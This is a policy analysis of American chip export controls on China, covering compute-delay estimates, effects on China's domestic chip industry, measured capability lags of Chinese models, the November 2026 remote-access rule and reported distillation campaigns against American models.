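These times assume that the chips keep working and that the actor learns the new methods. If a quarter of the chips failed every year without replacement, the wait would grow from 2.4 to 3.3 years at the threefold rate, but only from 1.2 to 1.3 years at the tenfold rate. If the stock instead grew 1.9-fold a year, as the Institute for Progress forecasts for China, the wait would be about 1.5 years at the threefold rate and 11 months at the tenfold rate.

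The same stock of chips can train more demanding capabilities over time, because each capability takes less compute to reach. If the compute required falls to a third each year, after four years it is 81 times lower. The 10,000 H100s could then train a model that originally took about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, 140 times as much as GPT-4.

China has far more than 10,000 H100s. The official statistics list 52 computing centres with over 10,000 AI chips each, though many of these chips are probably much weaker than an H100. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under five months without any improvement in methods. Such a cluster would use about 3% of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's figures imply for large clusters. No single company controls this supply, and much of it serves users or runs experiments, but a large Chinese company, or the government if it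 pooled chips from several, could probably assemble the cluster. A halt to new sales would then do little to delay the first Chinese model trained with that much compute. It would matter more for capabilities that need ten or a hundred times as much, and for smaller companies that depend on rented chips.

This conclusion does not depend on an accurate count. The top of ChinaTalk's April range is 2.7 times the bottom. An error of that size would move the date at which a fixed stock of chips becomes sufficient by about five months if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, or eleven months if it falls threefold. For the 10,000 H100s, uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes a larger difference, with the wait ranging from eight months to almost four years.

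## Does denial speed up the domestic chip industry?

A country that cannot buy foreign AI chips has a strong reason to make its own. If controls lead China to build its chip industry sooner, China may later recover some of the time it loses now. The controls would also become less effective, because foreign governments cannot withhold chips that China makes itself.

An extension of the delay formula shows when this would happen. Suppose controls cut an actor's supply of compute to a third, but a domestic industry develops in response and raises the supply's yearly growth from 1.5-fold to twofold. The actor has less compute than it would have had without controls for ln 3 / ln(2/1.5), or about 3.8 years, and more after that. Controls therefore delay any capability it would otherwise have reached in those 3.8 years and speed up any it would have reached later, however fast the training requirement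 falls. If growth rises only to 1.6-fold, the actor needs 17 years to make up the loss. Critics therefore have to show that controls made the Chinese industry grow much faster, not just that it is growing.

### The case for acceleration

Critics raised this objection before the main controls of October 2022. Three weeks earlier, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that broad limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and might do little damage to Chinese innovation.

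According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China had long wanted to depend less on American technology, but the controls brought in Chinese organisations that had been less committed to this goal. A company that can buy the best foreign chip has little reason to put up with a worse domestic one. When it loses that option, domestic suppliers gain revenue and a customer that reports faults in their chips.

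China's state funding for chips has also grown. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* lists national chip funds of $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from over 95% to under 60%.

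Software could make a switch to domestic chips hard to reverse. Chinese developers used to write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that uncertainty about future supplies has pushed them towards domestic alternatives, and that Huawei has benefited most. Moving to another company's chips is expensive, but a developer pays most of that cost only once. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), DeepSeek is reportedly training its next leading models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

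Some critics think the shortage has also improved Chinese methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and AI-generated training data. However, developers with plenty of chips can also benefit from efficient methods once DeepSeek publishes them.

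Chinese commentators make a similar case. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a cycle in which demand for AI raises chipmakers' profits, which pay for research. SMIC's profit rose 123.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that Huawei's rotating chairman has publicly thanked the United States for its sanctions.

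These statements are weak evidence, because a state newspaper and a sanctioned company both gain if Washington decides that controls backfire. Stronger evidence comes from Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, who conceded to the Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time".

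### How Chinese firms responded to a rule of 2007

The best statistical evidence for acceleration comes from an older control. In 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the bureau dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

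Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications for related technologies rose by 361%, but from such a low base that the increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier each year.

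Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison of importing firms using two other statistical methods. The increase in patents related to the restricted goods appeared with both, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant when they matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one. The supplier result is less certain because they had to use 2014 tax records to infer who supplied whom in earlier years.

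The study supports the critics' claim that controls push firms to innovate more, but not their whole conclusion. Patents measure effort better than output. The affected firms' sales also fell by 3.4% relative to the other firms'. Firms can innovate more and still be worse off than if they had kept their imports. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

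### A drive older than the controls

Defenders of the controls reply that China would have built the industry anyway. Gregory Allen makes this case in most detail in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024. A 2006 Chinese government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking equipment, including Chinese immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The modern series of American controls began only in April 2018, with a ban on chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE.

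Allen also compares industries, and concludes that technical difficulty predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American controls to prompt it. Within semiconductors, Bernstein Research found that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials.

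Before October 2022, foreign companies could legally sell parts and expert advice to most Chinese toolmakers, and Western equipment companies trained Chinese chipmakers and repaired their machines. The controls made China more eager to replace foreign suppliers, but they also took away some of the help it needed to do so.

Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. This is some evidence against the idea that the controls set off a boom. But growth rates often fall as companies get larger, and Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign machines at the time, which may have reduced demand for domestic ones. The figures also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where the controls may have had their largest effect.

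Allen concedes that the ZTE ban made a huge impression on Chinese leaders and companies. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, involving more than 800 full-time staff at the company and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting on fear of future controls. If fear has this effect, lifting the controls would not reverse it, because the United States could reimpose them. Allen therefore expects that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its efforts. This weakens the case for relaxing controls, but it also means that the first controls added to China's drive to replace American technology.

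### China's chip industry without the tool controls

Some defenders go further and argue that controls have left China's chip industry much smaller than it would have been. Christopher Miller, a historian of the chip industry, makes this argument in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He starts with one event that controls prevented and reasons about what would probably have followed, without using a formal model.

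Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked SMIC's purchase of its first EUV machine in 2019. Miller thinks SMIC would otherwise have bought many more, and that the Chinese government would have invested heavily to help it enter the market for advanced chips. SMIC would then have made far more advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel, second only to TSMC. Western companies would have expected lower profits and invested less. Access to better tools would also have helped CXMT make fast memory.

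Miller compares this with the actual industry in mid-2025. China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, and Huawei's largest source was a shell company that had illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC. Miller relied on the Commerce Department's low forecast of Huawei's output, but much of the contrast would remain with a higher one because Huawei depended on foreign parts.

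The evidence for Miller's account is strongest for older types of chip, because China could still buy most of the tools to make them. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times faster than world demand from 2014 to 2025. That capacity is now about half of the world total. Miller adds that this expansion discouraged Western investment, and he thinks SMIC would have had the same effect on investment in advanced chips if it had had EUV machines.

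It is less certain that SMIC would have gone from buying EUV machines to becoming the second-largest producer. Samsung and Intel own EUV machines too and remain far behind TSMC, so Miller has to assume that state money would have given SMIC something they lack. He also says little about SMIC's customers. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept ordering its processors from TSMC, and Chinese AI companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips, so fewer buyers would have needed SMIC even though it had better machines. Miller doesn't estimate SMIC's output or the probability of each step, so his account is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

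### Why chip controls and tool controls can have opposite effects

Miller considers how China would fare without controls on chipmaking tools, while the critics mostly describe the effects of controls on chips. Both can be right, because chip controls raise demand for domestic chips and tool controls limit how many China can make.

Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 units of computing power a year. With foreign tools, domestic factories could make 40 units, but they sell only 10 while better foreign chips are on sale. Without foreign tools, they can make only five. Domestic output is then as follows:

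| | Foreign tools on sale | Foreign tools barred |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips on sale | 10 | 5 |
| Foreign chips barred | 40 | 5 |

Barring only chips quadruples domestic output, whereas barring both chips and tools halves it. Once tools are barred, barring chips as well adds nothing to output at first, because domestic factories already sell everything they make. It does raise their prices and profits, and they can invest the profits in future capacity. Even a chip ban that speeds up domestic production causes a shortage at first, leaving buyers with 40 units of computing power instead of 100. Barring both chips and tools leaves them with five.

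The actual controls lie between these cases. They have kept EUV machines out of China, but AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) counts several hundred older lithography machines there and expects them to print millions of advanced dies in 2026. Reuters' *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear* reports that Chinese firms legally bought that much equipment from five leading suppliers in one year, 66% more than in 2022. A shortage of fast memory now limits Chinese output more than the supply of processor dies does, so extra demand cannot raise output much until the shortage eases. Allen warns that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of their benefits.

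Tool controls can also speed up domestic toolmaking, just as chip controls speed up chipmaking. In 2023, Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China by Allen's count, or 15% by Bernstein's. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on such equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, thinks this date is not credible for the most advanced chips. Tool controls therefore also weaken over time, though probably more slowly than chip controls.

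Supporters of chip sales instead want to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software so that Huawei gets fewer customers. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes this argument and disputes it. In the example, selling chips while barring tools does keep domestic chipmakers small and less profitable, but it also gives Chinese buyers 95 units of foreign computing power immediately. That defeats the purpose of a government trying to postpone a dangerous capability expected within a few years.

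The sales strategy also needs Beijing's cooperation. The H200 episode showed that Beijing can protect its chipmakers from foreign competition whether or not Washington permits exports. Washington and its allies have more influence over the supply of chipmaking tools.

### What would tell the accounts apart

If controls accelerated the industry, investment should have risen faster after each control than before it. The second chip fund, in 2019, was 32% larger than the first, and the third, in 2024, was 64% larger than the second. This fits the critics' account, but with only three funds, the effect of controls can't be separated from the growth of AI or of the Chinese economy. The toolmakers' research spending is evidence against the critics' account. A better test would compare yearly investment around the controls of 2018, 2019 and 2022 with investment in Chinese industries that faced no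 controls. Even then, the increase would appear to come before the control because companies like YMTC acted early.

SMIC's yields would show whether tool controls still limit production, but the company does not publish them. Persistently low yields on its densest chips would support Miller's view that the missing machines matter. If yields rose quickly, SMIC would be learning to make these chips without EUV. The critics' case would be strongest if the rise came on production lines using mainly Chinese machines, since yields on imported machines could improve through practice alone.

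Market share is a good measure of competitiveness only when buyers can choose freely. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS, but for much of that year neither Washington nor Beijing let Nvidia compete freely. Chinese companies' orders for chips to use abroad are better evidence of what they prefer, because Beijing's import limits don't apply to them. ByteDance and Alibaba sought Nvidia H200s for Southeast Asia, which suggests that two of China's largest buyers still wanted American chips, though the reason may have been a shortage of Chinese chips rather than a difference in quality.

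## Observed lags of Chinese and open-weight models under the controls

American chip controls have been in force since October 2022, long enough to compare when American and Chinese developers reached the same level of ability. The best Chinese models of 2026 have been roughly two to ten months behind American models, depending on the test. The controls are only one of many causes of this lag, which is still much shorter than the two to three years Scharre projected in 2024.

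### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025, it compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. For each score that both groups had reached, Epoch measured how much later the first open model reached it. The average lag since 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

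An open model counted as having caught up with a closed one once the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. By this measure, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. The lag disappeared for a time in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

This method ignores scores that no open model has reached yet, so it is slow to show a growing gap. Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results. It counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

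The average lag was four months by this rule, and six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. The rise from about three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the methods differ and four months lies within the earlier interval.

Whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro may depend on which rule is used. K2.6, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was still behind under the stricter rule. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the two could count as equal under the more generous rule.

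The gap in points fits the stricter rule better. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Meta and other American companies made some of the best open models before 2026, so comparing open and closed models is also not the same as comparing China and the United States. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

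Some estimates measure the lag only on the day a new model comes out, which makes it look shorter. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* takes each open model that beat all earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis index and finds the first closed model with the same score. By this measure, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu).

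Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches a closed model that is three months old. The lag is three months on release day, grows to nine months just before the next release, and averages six. If the developer released only once a year, the average would rise to nine months, even though each model was just as close to the frontier on release day.

### How the choice of test changes the figure

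Developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public, so private tests are usually a better guide to general ability. According to the company blog Kimchi, a May 2026 analysis of 17 tests by Håvard Tveit Ihle found that open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private ones. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that GLM-5.2 also did worse on tests that were harder to prepare for.

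However, outsiders cannot check private tests. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated, partly from such tests, that a DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the frontier. In the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter objected that only the US government could run some of the tests, and that a Chinese evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

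Developers' own results can make the lag look almost nonexistent. In July 2026, Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 on 35 tests it had chosen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

SPAR Research (2026) found that developers reported scores on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, and that this inflation did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. It therefore distorts the lag mainly when a Chinese company's own scores are compared with independent scores for an American model. SPAR's estimates of the gap between the two countries still varied almost fivefold depending on the measure.

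The measured lag also depends on the test conditions. Kimchi reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GLM-5.2 trailed the strongest models without tools but beat GPT-5.5 when it could use tools such as web search.

When the goal is to delay a specific dangerous capability, a test of that capability is more useful than a general index. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The institute had put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. On the general Artificial Analysis index, V4-Pro was only 2.2 months behind.

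The lag may have grown again in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, but does not describe the method. It also reports that in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap arose because the index had added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

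| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, 2023–2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on release | 3.4 |
| Ihle, in Kimchi | Open and closed models on public tests | 4–6 |
| Ihle, in Kimchi | Open and closed models on private tests | 8–10 |
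| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Two Chinese models on cyber tasks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |

### Why the lag is shorter than projected

The compute penalty was smaller than Scharre projected. He assumed that the controls would work perfectly and hold China to chips from 2020, but Chinese companies legally bought faster chips and obtained others by smuggling and renting.

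Leaks are only part of the explanation, because Chinese developers still had much less compute than American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with a constant supply one-tenth the size of the leader's should be a year behind. An average lag of seven months would require a fall of about fiftyfold a year, or 26-fold if the follower's compute also doubled every year, whereas Scharre had assumed a fall of 2.7-fold.

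Companies' total spending could exaggerate the difference, since American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. But estimates for individual models show a similar gap. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the second figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, with about an eleventh of the compute.

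Chinese developers probably made up some of the difference through distillation and skilled staff, the two explanations that *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers. They could also learn from published research. The lag may also be larger than it appears, because public tests make the followers look more capable than they are and, as Epoch notes, leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

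How much tighter controls would lengthen the lag depends on how Chinese developers have kept up. If they mainly rented foreign chips, blocking those rentals should lengthen the lag considerably. If they mainly relied on distillation, better protection of American models would matter more. Controls would have the least effect if the developers had mainly kept up by becoming very efficient.

### Why a lag is not a delay

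The measured lags set a rough upper limit on how long the controls have delayed Chinese AI. They do not give the delay itself, because nobody can observe when Chinese developers would have reached the same capabilities without the controls. The delay can be longer than the lag only if China would otherwise have reached the capability first, or if the controls also slowed the American leader. If the true lag is six to ten months, the controls have probably not delayed the capabilities tested so far by two years. This limit applies only to capabilities that Chinese developers have already reached, under controls that leaked. Better-enforced controls could cause a longer delay for a capability that needs far more compute.

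A partial comparison with companies that can buy any chip shows that a company can fall behind without a chip shortage. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, an updated DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 scored 136.2. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April, scored 133.5, and the French model Mistral Medium 3, released in May, scored 134.2.

But the records of Mistral and Meta don't show what a Chinese developer would have achieved without the controls. Mistral has much less money than the largest Chinese companies, and Meta may have used its resources poorly on Llama 4. Meta recovered within a year. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6 scored later that month. Plentiful chips may have helped, but Epoch's data cannot show whether they did.

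Comparing the lag before and after a control came into force is no easier, because both the controls and the ways around them kept changing. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in South-East Asia have increasingly rented computing capacity to Chinese customers since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its review of some chip exports to China in January 2026. A few months later, it confirmed that suppliers still needed a licence, under a 2023 requirement, to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries (Holland & Knight, 2026). The lag on the Artificial Analysis index shrank between 2024 and mid-2026, but distillation and new training methods were spreading at the same time.

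### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A new American rule gives a better chance to see what losing compute does, because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November 2026, saying it was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

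Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

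To prevent evasion, the bureau counts linked data centres together and includes indirect access, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also presumes that a supplier knew a licence was necessary if a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers. The rule also covers computing power that someone else uses to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). There is an exception for commercial recommendation systems that do not generate content.

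A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

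Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The American broadcaster VOA reports that the bureau's guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027. The bureau will decide each application individually, but it has not explained what it will consider or what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence by the deadline. The rule could therefore cut off most of the rented compute or very little of it. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that earlier rules already restricted some remote access, so some of the change began before November.

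The threshold also permits substantial training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which the same chips could perform in under six months. A data centre just below the threshold could therefore train a model like the best Chinese ones of 2025, if the developer needed no compute for experiments. The rule matters more for the much larger models that Chinese companies planned for 2027.

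### Reported effects on Chinese developers

The most detailed reports come from unnamed sources cited by Reuters, who say Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. One of them said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule can hardly explain why Z.ai missed its November date. It had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the problem, and existing data centres could continue their services until February. The same person partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 on 23 November, but built it on an existing model a quarter of the size.

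Moonshot depends more on rented chips, most of them abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally have followed around January 2027. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that K4 could be delayed to about mid-2027, and that the interval between major releases could double to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power. The person believed China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and began looking for capacity in Europe.

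Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. The longer interval assumes that Moonshot loses all its foreign compute, which may not happen if the bureau grants licences. A second unnamed person said that defences against distillation had also slowed the company, so a delay to K4 would not measure the effect of the rule alone.

According to the Hindustan Times, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These public statements are better evidence than anonymous reports, but they are forecasts, and neither executive estimated the delay in months.

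The effect of the controls probably differs by company size. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get the best Chinese chips first. Smaller companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek have fewer chips in reserve, and they need to release new models often to attract investment.

Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to reach as much as nine months. It gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible. If releases came every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag would rise by three months, from about six to nine. But the Chinese frontier would slow by that much only if all the leading companies were affected as badly as Moonshot, because if only one is late, another can take its place.

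### What 2027 could show

The rule and the stronger defences against distillation arrived at nearly the same time, but they should affect different models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the loss of distillation would first slow updates to existing models, because developers use the outputs of other companies' models in the later stages of training. The loss of rented chips would mainly affect the long initial training runs for new flagship models. If the distillation defences matter more, minor updates should already have slowed before February 2027. If the rule matters more, updates should continue roughly on schedule while flagships arrive late, mainly from mid-2027.

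Differences between companies would provide more evidence. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. If the rule were the main cause, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek after February. If all four slowed about equally, distillation would be a more likely cause, especially if developers outside China who rely on it also slowed.

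Test results could also help distinguish the effects of losing distillation from those of a compute shortage. According to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, distilled models do better on tests than on less common tasks. If Chinese developers lost access to distillation, they should therefore lose more ground on public tests than on private ones, whereas a compute shortage should hurt both.

The gap could also grow because American models improve faster, so Chinese models' rate of improvement is worth tracking as well as their lag. If Chinese models kept gaining as many points a year as before, neither the rule nor the distillation defences would have slowed them much.

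A small effect would be harder to interpret, because the bureau might have granted most licences, Chinese companies might have rented chips through middlemen in countries such as Japan and Kazakhstan, or domestic chips might have replaced foreign ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the domestic chips' software as unreliable and poorly documented, but expects Chinese developers to train on them at a higher cost when they cannot get Western chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. A flagship model trained entirely on Huawei chips and released on time would show that domestic chips can replace rented ones, not that compute doesn't matter.

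All these comparisons involve only about half a dozen companies, each with one or two flagship releases a year, and releases are often late for ordinary technical reasons, so only a large effect of the controls would be noticeable.

Forecasts made before the rule give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model, in early 2027. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it would not take that long. Both men run AI companies and may have had other reasons for their predictions. But if the first Chinese model at that level arrived only in late 2027, the difference would suggest that the rule and the distillation defences together caused a delay of more than six months.

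## Developers' reports on distillation and released weights

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with roughly a tenth of the compute. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher", may be part of the reason. Distillation and open-weight models can both end the delay from chip controls well before an actor has enough chips to train a model with the dangerous capability on its own.

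### How a teacher saves compute

A developer working alone has to search for good training data by generating many candidate solutions, discarding the wrong ones and testing which of the rest improve its model. A teacher model's answers already contain the results of such a search, so the developer's own model, the student, can imitate them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four uses of a teacher: writing new training examples, supplying step-by-step reasoning, cleaning existing data and grading the student's answers.

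Much distillation is legitimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when a company distils its own models or an open model's licence allows it. The disputes of 2026 concern companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

The clearest measurement of the savings still comes from DistilBERT, which Epoch AI says nearly matched its teacher with thirty to forty times less training compute. A saving that large is equivalent to waiting about a year and a half if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, or more than three years if it falls threefold a year.

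That figure leaves out the compute spent on the teacher, and it may not carry over to commercial models. DistilBERT's developers could see the probability the teacher gave to every possible word, whereas customers of a commercial model usually see only its text. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the original form of distillation impossible with such models, so developers now train on the teacher's text instead.

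For recent reasoning models, the evidence covers distillation's effect on test scores but not how much compute it saves. CNAS cites limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation clearly improved results on specific tests. Measuring the compute saving properly would require training the same large model with and without the teacher's data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparisons of finished models are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese developers prioritize them.

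### What the student still has to do

A student needs a strong base model, which takes a long, expensive pre-training run. It also needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them.

A teacher can still make reinforcement learning more productive. CNAS explains that a student that has already imitated good solutions can solve more practice problems, so it learns from harder ones. The teacher can also grade long answers that the student could not judge reliably. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, makes the stronger claim that distillation lets a competitor extract the abilities that reinforcement learning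 has produced. Both views can be true if the student can copy much of what the teacher has learned but needs its own large-scale training to go beyond it.

Distillation also takes skill. Lambert notes that adding a teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict.

### The campaigns developers reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with much higher counts:

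| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. They cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total was less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's.

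The counts also overstate the amount of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the companies may have used others only to answer customers.

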